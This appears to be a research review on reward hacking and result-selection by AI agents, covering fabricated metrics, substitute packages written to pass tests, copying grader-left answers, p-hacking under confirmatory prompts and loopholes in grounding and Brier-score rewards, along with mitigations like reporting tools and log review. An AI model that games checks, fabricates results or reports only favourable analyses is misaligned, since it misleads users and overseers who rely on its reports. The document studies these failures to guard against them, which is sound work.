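DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero come from the same base model, but developers trained V3 mainly on example answers and R1-Zero by reward alone. The difference in their hacking rates is therefore some of the best evidence here that training by reward encourages hacking. However, their later training differed in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reward. The low rates are also imprecise, since V3's 0.6% is only one or two of roughly 275 scored results.

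All 13 models took more shortcuts on the harder tasks, although the shortcuts themselves were the same. The harder tasks had more data, tighter limits and other complications, and an honest solution typically took 23 tool calls instead of 12. A low shortcut rate on easy tasks therefore doesn't guarantee a low rate on hard ones. Shortcuts also became much more common when agents had to complete a sequence of steps that included a fifth, which was the first whose result they couldn't check themselves because the grader used hidden data. Honest work may then have looked less likely to succeed, which would make a shortcut more attractive.

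Not all of these shortcuts produced invented results. About a quarter involved reading files that the grader had left accessible, which can yield a correct answer. About a third involved skipping required steps, for example by making up intermediate files, much as R1-Zero made up its accuracy measures.

### Scoring the cheating itself

Cheating also makes it harder to measure what a model can do. Suppose a model completes 60 of 100 tasks, 20 of them by cheating. Its success rate is 60% if the evaluator accepts every completed task, 40% if cheating counts as failure, and 50% if the evaluator drops those 20 tasks and scores only the other 80.

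Thaman reports nearly equal success rates for o3 (87.9%) and Claude Opus 4.5 (88.5%), but counts a correct result as a success even when the agent took a shortcut. If all of o3's shortcuts led to successes, counting them as failures would lower its rate to 76.1%, while Claude's would stay the same. The actual drop is probably smaller, because some shortcuts fail when the grader recomputes the result.

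The choice also affects estimates of how long a task a model can complete. Kwa and colleagues at METR, which evaluates AI models, estimate the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time. Thaman points out that the METR group's 2025 test software could not detect shortcuts, so a model that cheated would seem able to handle longer tasks. In the example with 100 tasks, the model's success rate would be above, below or exactly 50% depending on how the evaluator treated the cheating. Naboulsi notes that in August 2026, Artificial Analysis began giving zero points to any attempt in its coding index that it had identified as reward hacking.

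### How a safeguard can become a target

Agents in these experiments satisfied checks without doing the work. R1-Zero invented numbers for a check that required three of them, and Matter's agents wrote substitute packages to pass software tests. Neither experiment trained a model on a grounding check or a reward for hedging, so it is only an inference, though a plausible one, that those safeguards would fail in similar ways if developers used them as rewards.

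Besides printing an invented total to get it an identifier, a model could learn other ways to raise its score on a grounding check while making its answer less useful. A reward for each number that passes could encourage it to pad its answer with correct but irrelevant sums, just as Naboulsi's program favoured answers with more citations. A penalty for each number that fails could encourage vague claims such as "sales grew strongly".

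Rewarding a model for hedging has a similar weakness. If every "approximately" earns a small bonus, the best strategy is to add the word to every figure, whether or not the figure is uncertain. The Brier score is harder to exploit because it penalises confidence that is too high or too low. If an answer has a probability p of being right and the model states a confidence of q, its expected Brier score is

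p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

For a given answer, the score is lowest (best) when q = p, which rewards honesty about confidence. But the second term is zero when p is zero, so a model could earn a perfect score by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong, such as "second-quarter revenue was 7", and stating a confidence of 0%.

Giving a point for a right answer and subtracting the Brier score removes this loophole. The expected reward is then

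p − (q − p)² − p(1 − p) = p² − (q − p)²

If the model reports its confidence honestly, its expected score is p², where p is the probability that its answer is right. The model therefore does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating its confidence accurately. The grader still needs the right answers, and a figure recalled from training would score as well as one calculated from the data. A developer also needs a separate check, never used in the reward, to tell whether training has improved the work or only the score.

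### Giving the agent an honest way to fail

Credit for an honest failure report raises h in the incentive model. Matter's experiments come close to testing this, although they changed only the agents' instructions and tools, not a training reward. Matter built a simpler agent and tried several measures on two projects with an unobtainable package. The table shows how many of 16 runs ended with a pass, which meant the agent had cheated.

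| Measures | Qwen3.5-Plus | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 16 |
| A tool for reporting problems | 16 | 16 |
| A general policy against reward hacking | 16 | 16 |
| The policy and the tool | 16 | 5 |
| The policy, the tool and an explicit ban on substitutes | 2 | 0 |
| A direct ban in the prompt | 3 | 0 |
| A direct ban and a tool that ends the run | 0 | 0 |

A reporting tool alone made no difference. The agents also needed to be told exactly what not to do, and Qwen needed a clear way to stop. With the ban but no clear way to stop, Qwen cheated in three runs and kept working until the step limit in the other 13. When filing a report ended the run, Qwen reported the failure in 15 of 16 runs and reached the step limit in the other. On a third project, which the agents could set up properly, they succeeded every time and never reported a false problem, so these measures didn't make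 them too cautious there.

The samples are small, and the last measure didn't transfer easily to existing systems. One of them, Repo2Run, reminded the agent after every step to make the tests pass. With the measure in place, Qwen still cheated in all 16 runs, and in 13 when Matter also changed how the agent used its tools. Apparently, an agent that is constantly told to pass a test can ignore both a rule and a way out. The cheating stopped only when Matter replaced the prompt and removed the reminders.

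Other researchers have also found that models cheat less when they can report a problem. As Matter reports, Gomez tested eight models on coding tasks and found that reward hacking fell from 23.6% to 15.0% when models had a way to report problems, to 9.7% when they had a written policy, and to 5.3% when they had both. In *ImpossibleBench*, a set of coding tasks whose tests contradict the instructions, telling GPT-5 to stop and report the conflict reduced cheating from 92% to 1% on simple tasks, but only from 66% to 54% on larger ones. Letting it ask for human help reduced cheating on the larger tasks to 9%.

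### Training against concealment

Developers can also train models to admit failures and shortcuts. In the incentive model, this means giving credit for a truthful account even if the task failed. GPT-5 offers some indirect evidence that such training can work. Guo and colleagues found that it never concealed the failure when a file didn't exist online. It often wrote a substitute file, but always labelled it as synthetic. The researchers think it disclosed these failures because OpenAI had specifically trained it against deception.

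GPT-5 answered without disclosing the problem in 63% of tasks where it couldn't open a file and in 75% of tasks where the file lacked the information needed. If the training made GPT-5 honest about nonexistent files, that honesty didn't carry over to these simpler situations. There was no version of GPT-5 without the training to compare it with, so the size of the training's effect is unknown.

### Reviewing what the agent did

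A reviewer who reads only the finished answer sees only what the agent chose to report. Execution logs raise the probability of detection, d, because they also show which data the agent loaded, which commands failed and which files it created. *FabScore* (Zhao, Ng and colleagues, 2026) defines fabrication as something such a review can check: a difference between the methods a paper describes and those in its code, or between the results the paper reports and those the code produces.

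Luo and colleagues measured how much logs and code help a language model judge whether automated research projects contain flaws such as selective reporting or misused measures. The model's verdicts were right 51% of the time when it saw only the paper, and 74% of the time when it also saw the logs and code.

Records of actions are also more useful than the agent's written reasoning. In 72% of the shortcuts Thaman found in models with visible reasoning, the agent openly explained the shortcut, usually as a sensible way to save time. A reviewer who read only the reasoning would have had no explicit warning of the other 28%. Thaman's detection rules used commands and file changes instead. A manual check confirmed 47 of 50 flagged cases and found no shortcuts in 50 unflagged ones, although a sample that small could easily contain none even if a few percent of unflagged cases were shortcuts.

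Reading the logs of agents' runs can also help identify which opportunities for shortcuts to remove. One o3 agent was supposed to search a large log file for certain records, but it found the answers in a file the grader had left in a nearby folder and copied them. Once that folder was inaccessible, o3 did the search properly. Across all models, restricting access to such files, checking each step and making the graders stricter reduced shortcuts from 6.5% to 0.8% of results. The success rate fell only from 83.2% to 82.8%, so the agents could do nearly all of the work without shortcuts.

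## Choosing the analysis that gives the wanted result

An agent can mislead the user by choosing which calculation to report, even if it runs every calculation correctly and doesn't tamper with the data or the grader. In the revenue table, revenue rose 4.5% from April to May and 19.8% from March to May. It rose 10.3% from January and February combined to April and May combined, but fell 7.7% from February to March. All four figures are grounded, but if the user hopes for good news and the agent reports only that revenue grew 19.8% in two months, the user doesn't learn that the comparison starts from the lowest month in the table.

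A specification is one complete choice of variables, sample, model and test. Specification search, also called p-hacking, means trying many specifications and reporting those that give a wanted result. A reader can use a log of executed code to confirm that the code produced the 19.8% figure, but checking that one figure can't show what the answer left out.

### How a search finds effects that don't exist

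Analysts usually test a claim against the null hypothesis that there is no effect. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. By convention, a result is significant if its p-value is 5% or less, so a test has a 5% chance of a false positive when the null hypothesis is true. With k independent tests of true null hypotheses, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95ᵏ.

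| Number of tests | Chance of at least one false positive |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 23% |
| 20 | 64% |
| 60 | 95% |

Suppose a shop changes the colour of its website, which affects nothing, and an agent tests 20 unrelated outcomes, such as order size, returns and complaints. The agent will probably find at least one statistically significant change by chance. If it reports only that complaints fell (p = 0.03), the p-value is correct for that test, but readers will assume the agent ran no others.

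Specifications that use the same data usually give similar results, so the chance of at least one false positive is often lower than in the table. If all 20 tests always agreed, the chance would be 5%, the same as for a single test. An analyst who knows how many tests were run can correct for them by dividing the 5% threshold by that number. With 20 tests, a p-value has to be 0.25% or less, which keeps the overall chance of a false positive at 5% or below, whether or not the tests give similar results. The count has to include every test the agent discarded.

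The same problem affects backtests of trading strategies. A strategy's Sharpe ratio is its average return above that of a safe investment, divided by the standard deviation of its returns. Suppose 100 independent strategies are worthless, each with a true Sharpe ratio of 0 and a standard deviation of 10% a year. Over one year, each strategy's measured Sharpe ratio is roughly a random draw from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The highest of 100 such draws averages about 2.5, so the best strategy will seem to have earned about 25 percentage points more than a safe investment. The chance of a ratio that high is 0.6% for a single strategy chosen beforehand and 46% for the best of 100.

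The winner's expected Sharpe ratio is 0 in a new year that played no part in the choice. An analyst can therefore detect the error by testing the winner alone on that year's data, but picking the best of all 100 again would give another ratio of about 2.5. The new year should also come after the model's training data ends, to avoid look-ahead bias. Without new data, the analyst can still judge the result using the number of strategies tried. The best of 100 worthless strategies exceeds 3.3 only about 5% of the time, and 2.5 is well below that threshold.

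### Cheap runs enlarge the search

Agents make it cheap to try many specifications. In *Nonstandard Errors in AI Agents*, Gao and Xiao (2026) had agents explore 66 gigabytes of share-trading data, test six hypotheses and write a report. The median run cost $3.17 and took 53 minutes. In the study they modeled theirs on, similar work took 164 human teams an estimated 27 person-years. At the agents' median cost, 20 complete analyses would cost about $63. A user who starts 20 sessions and keeps the most convenient result has carried out a specification search, even if each agent ran only one analysis and the log of the chosen session shows no sign of the search.

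Agents also search through analyses within a single session. In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) simulated 100 trials of an employment programme, each with 2,000 participants. The data covered nine outcomes, such as earnings and health, at 6 and 12 months, and the programme had no effect on any of them. In the prompt, the researchers asked the agent for a "compelling, defensible finding" to motivate the next study, and encouraged it to explain its choice and discuss how exploratory the finding was.

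GPT-6-Luna reported a significant effect in 97 of the 99 trials where its code worked. GPT-6.1-Sol did so 88% of the time, and Claude Opus 5.5 did so 54% of the time. Testing 18 independent outcomes once each would produce a significant result by chance in only about 60% of trials, so GPT-6-Luna probably also searched through subgroups or different versions of the regression. When the researchers gave it real data from three published experiments, with the treatment shuffled or a fictitious one added, 97% of its findings were also significant.

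The agent's statistical programs worked properly. When Gunsilius and colleagues took programs it had written for such trials and ran them on new data without effects, the results were significant only 4.1–5.9% of the time, about as often as they should be. The false positives came from choosing the analysis and testing it on the same data.

An agent can't reliably correct for this itself. Some agents adjusted their p-values for the number of tests, but they had chosen which tests to count after seeing the data. In a separate analysis of attitudes to immigration, GPT-6-Luna explicitly tried to limit its search, but was still 2.42 times as likely to choose its analysis again when the result was significant.

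Gunsilius and colleagues therefore measure the search from outside by running the agent again on random parts of the data. They multiply the reported p-value by

λ = P(agent chooses this analysis, given a p-value at least this low) / P(agent chooses this analysis)

Suppose an agent chooses between two analyses and picks analysis A with probability 1 minus A's p-value. When there is no effect, it picks A half the time overall, but 97.5% of the time when A's p-value is 0.05 or less. This selection makes p-values of 0.05 or less 0.975/0.5 = 1.95 times as common among the reported A results. Multiplying a reported p-value of 0.05 by 1.95 to correct for this gives 0.0975, which is no longer significant at the 0.05 level.

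In the simulated trials, GPT-6-Luna chose its original analysis again in 10.1% of the samples where that analysis had a p-value at least as low as the reported one, but in 0.3% of the others. Where the researchers could calculate the multiplier, its median was 19, which would turn a p-value of 0.01 into 0.19. The correction reduced false positives from 98% to 5.1%.

This took 640 further agent runs for each analysis. The correction also makes real effects harder to detect. When the programme truly raised employment by 6.2 percentage points, a test specified in advance detected the increase 79% of the time. The corrected test, with 240 further runs, rejected its null hypothesis in only about half the trials. The method requires independent units, such as people, so it doesn't apply to share prices or monthly revenue. It doesn't account for a user who keeps changing the prompt until a result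 appears, and it relies on agents to describe their own analyses accurately.

### When the user asks for significance

An agent may refuse to search for an analysis that gives the wanted result if the request is blunt enough. *Reporting Under Pressure* (Balani and Panda, 2026) describes a February 2026 experiment in which Asher and colleagues had two coding agents analyse data from four published political science studies with null or nearly null results. The 640 runs covered eight kinds of prompt, which varied the description of the research and the pressure for a significant result.

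Under ordinary prompts, the agents' estimates stayed stable. When directly asked for significant results, the agents refused and called the request scientific misconduct. But when a prompt presented searching through specifications as a way to report uncertainty, they searched systematically and produced inflated estimates. The inflation was larger when a study's design left more choices open.

The second kind of request is harder to recognise because analysts normally try several specifications to show how uncertain a result is. This becomes misleading when the agent reports only the most favourable one. The agents in the employment simulation searched through specifications even though the request was not framed as a way to show uncertainty, perhaps because the prompt never mentioned significance and they could choose the outcome.

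### The same estimates, the opposite verdict

A search can also affect only the conclusion. Each task in SocSci-Repro-Bench, the benchmark by Alizadeh and colleagues, has one correct answer. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) instead asked agents an open question, whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. Earlier, 73 human teams had analyzed the same international survey data, and their estimates ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive.

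Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7 and Codex with GPT-5.5 each did 20 runs with a neutral prompt and 20 with a confirmatory prompt, which told them to explore defensible approaches and "select the results that most closely align with the hypothesis". People then judged whether each run's written conclusion supported the hypothesis.

| | Claude Code, neutral | Claude Code, confirmatory | Codex, neutral | Codex, confirmatory |
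|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimates that were significantly negative | 18.7% | 26.0% | 23.4% | 24.7% |
| Runs that supported the hypothesis | 2 of 20 | 18 of 20 | 3 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Plans with an explicit decision rule | 11 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 3 of 20 |

The changes in the estimates are small enough to be due to chance, but the share of Claude Code's verdicts that supported the hypothesis rose from 10% to 90%. This change didn't require new estimates, because runs with the neutral prompt already produced an average of 53 estimates each, of which about ten were significantly negative. Those ten are enough to argue for the hypothesis if the conclusion disregards the rest. A reader would have to see all the estimates, not just the conclusion, to notice the mismatch.

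Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the change mainly to missing decision rules, such as accepting the hypothesis only if at least four of six coefficients were significantly negative. Of the 12 confirmatory runs whose plans had no rule, at least ten supported the hypothesis. But 18 confirmatory runs supported it in total, so at least six of the eight with a rule must have too. With the neutral prompt, none of the 11 runs with a rule supported the hypothesis. So a rule written by the agent gave little protection when the prompt asked for a particular answer.

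Claude Code often planned a rule and then left it out of its conclusions, which quoted a planned rule in ten of the neutral runs but only two of the confirmatory ones. In one confirmatory run, it introduced an after-the-fact rule that counted effects in the expected direction rather than significant effects. Codex more often adopted rules that accepted the hypothesis if either of two coefficients was significantly negative, which nearly doubles the chance of a false positive if the two are independent.

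The user should therefore write the decision rule before the agent sees the data, and an ordinary program should apply it to the results. The user also has to fix the specification in advance, or the agent can still search for estimates that satisfy the rule. This limits the agent's freedom to explore, which is often the reason for using an agent. A practical compromise is to let the agent explore one part of the data and then test its best idea once on the rest, although splitting the data leaves less power to detect an effect in each part.

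### Interpreting results that are already fixed

Balani and Panda removed the choice of specification by giving a model a finished summary of statistical results and asking it for an interpretation. They used four summaries, each with a different pattern, and four prompts, which included a neutral request, an instruction to find all possible support, and an instruction to be brutally critical. They collected 30 responses for each combination, 480 in total. The table shows how often the responses drew the wrong conclusion.

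| Results in the summary | Neutral | Honest assessment | Find support | Brutal criticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A real effect | 0% | 0% | 3% | 97% |
| An apparent effect explained by another variable | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| No effect, with a large sample | 0% | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| No clear effect, with a small sample | 3% | 13% | 100% | 70% |

Two combinations account for 59 of the 88 wrong conclusions, and a third, brutal criticism of the small sample, accounts for another 21, bringing the total to 91%. Balani and Panda write that the first two alone account for nearly all of them, which overstates their share.

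The 100% mostly reflects overconfident negative conclusions, even though the user had asked for good news. When told to look for support in the small sample, the model mostly claimed that the study credibly showed no effect, but 24 observations were too few to tell.

Under brutal criticism, the model doubted a real effect 97% of the time, questioning the sample size or the suspicious uniformity of the results. Having a second model attack a finding in this way is therefore a poor check on a specification search, because its doubts are no help in telling real effects from false ones. Brutal criticism also made the tone more negative or defensive in 83–100% of responses, whatever the data showed, so a critical tone gave little information about the quality of the evidence.

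All these rates depend on a language model that judged each response against the correct interpretation. The judge seems to have applied its instructions loosely. It was supposed to report a change of tone alone only if the conclusion was essentially right, but for brutal criticism of the real effect, it reported this for all 30 responses even though it marked 29 of their conclusions as wrong. The 100% depends on how strictly the judge separated "the study can't tell" from "the study found a credible null". Each pattern also had only one summary, so the 30 responses show how consistently the model interpreted one example, not how it would interpret other data with the same pattern.

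### Agents that disagree without any pressure

Agents can reach different results even with identical instructions and no preferred answer. Gao and Xiao gave 150 Claude Code agents ten years of trading data for a fund that tracks the S&P 500 and asked, among other questions, whether daily trading volume had changed. The 90 agents that measured volume in dollars found growth of about 6.1% a year, while the 60 that counted shares found a decline of about 4.6%. Both can be right, because a rising share price can increase the dollar value of trading even as the number of shares traded falls. A user who wants either answer can pick a report that gives it, and checking the calculation would not reveal an error.

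The agents agreed much more when the question defined the measure. All 150 found that the quoted bid-ask spread, the gap between the best buying and selling prices, had narrowed. The middle half of the estimates spanned 0.43 percentage points a year, compared with 10.69 for volume. A precise question therefore leaves much less room to search for an analysis that gives the wanted result.

Agreement can also come from imitation. The agents' estimates were about as spread out after they revised their reports in response to AI reviewers' criticism as before. Gao and Xiao then showed them the five highest-rated reports. For measures on which the agents converged, the spread of the middle half of the estimates shrank by 80–99%. Of 87 agents that had used one measure of market efficiency, 62 switched to another that the top reports used. Gao and Xiao interpret this as copying, since agents switched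 whether or not the analysis justified it. Agreement reached this way is therefore weak evidence that the chosen measure was better.

Reporting the whole distribution of results lets readers see how much depends on such choices, but a single average can hide this. Across the 150 agents, estimated volume growth averaged about 1.8% a year, which describes neither the agents that measured dollars nor those that measured shares. A useful report would show both clusters and explain this difference. The blog post *Living the metascience dream (or nightmare) with AI for science* (2026) also raises the question of what anyone should conclude from a large collection of specifications. If the user asked about the number of shares traded, the 90 estimates measured in dollars are irrelevant, however many there are.

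The distribution can also be too narrow. All 150 agents fitted a straight-line trend over time, either to the values or to their logarithms. None compared each period with the one before, which human teams often do. Running more copies of the same agent might not show the result of that comparison.

The prompt can also shift the whole distribution of results. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026), agents built on four models tested one hypothesis on each of three data sets. The prompts ranged from calling the hypothesis implausible to explicitly encouraging a search for support. The share of runs that supported the hypothesis differed by 34 to 66 percentage points between these two extremes, depending on the data set.

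Another model audited the full record of each run and accepted 3,303 of 4,946. It rejected 57% of the runs whose prompts most strongly encouraged searching, compared with 23% of those with a neutral prompt, so the audit caught many unsound analyses. But the prompt still influenced the results among the runs it accepted. Each of those analyses could be defensible by itself, so an auditor that examines one run at a time can't detect that someone chose the prompt or the run to get a particular result.

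### Reward hacking, sycophancy or obedience

The simplest explanation for Claude Code's change of verdict is obedience, because the prompt told it to select results that fit the hypothesis. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to fit its answer to what the user seems to want, and the term would apply if Claude Code had selected those results without being told to. Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* that the term has no consistent definition and that people also apply it to excessive praise and to withholding criticism.

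Some evidence suggests that a stated belief has much less influence than an order. Alizadeh and colleagues also tried a prompt that described the agent as a social scientist who believes that immigration reduces support for social policy. Claude Code then supported the hypothesis in five of 20 runs instead of two, and Codex in four instead of three. These increases could easily be due to chance. Bertran and colleagues found that calling a hypothesis plausible rather than implausible made only a modest difference compared with asking for support. Neither test is ideal, because Alizadeh and colleagues gave the belief to the agent, not to the user, and the prompts Bertran and colleagues used described only the hypothesis.

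The request for a "compelling" finding is harder to classify. It doesn't mention significance, but many analysts would take it to mean a significant result. An agent that searches for one could be following the request as it understands it, or guessing what would please the user. Gunsilius and colleagues used no neutral prompt in their simulations, so their results can't distinguish these explanations.

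None of these experiments changed a model's training reward, so they can't show that training caused the behaviour. But reward hacking can also occur within a single task. Journals and managers judge an analysis by whether its p-value is below the 5% threshold, and an agent that tries different analyses until one passes meets that standard while making the evidence less reliable. This can be reward hacking even if the user ordered the search.

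The remedy depends on why agents search for an analysis that gives the wanted result. If they do it because training rewarded impressive findings, developers would have to change the reward, but if they do it because users ask them to, a model that follows instructions better could make the problem worse. Readers can't tell the cause from the finished report alone, so Bertran and colleagues want researchers to publish their prompts along with their code and data.
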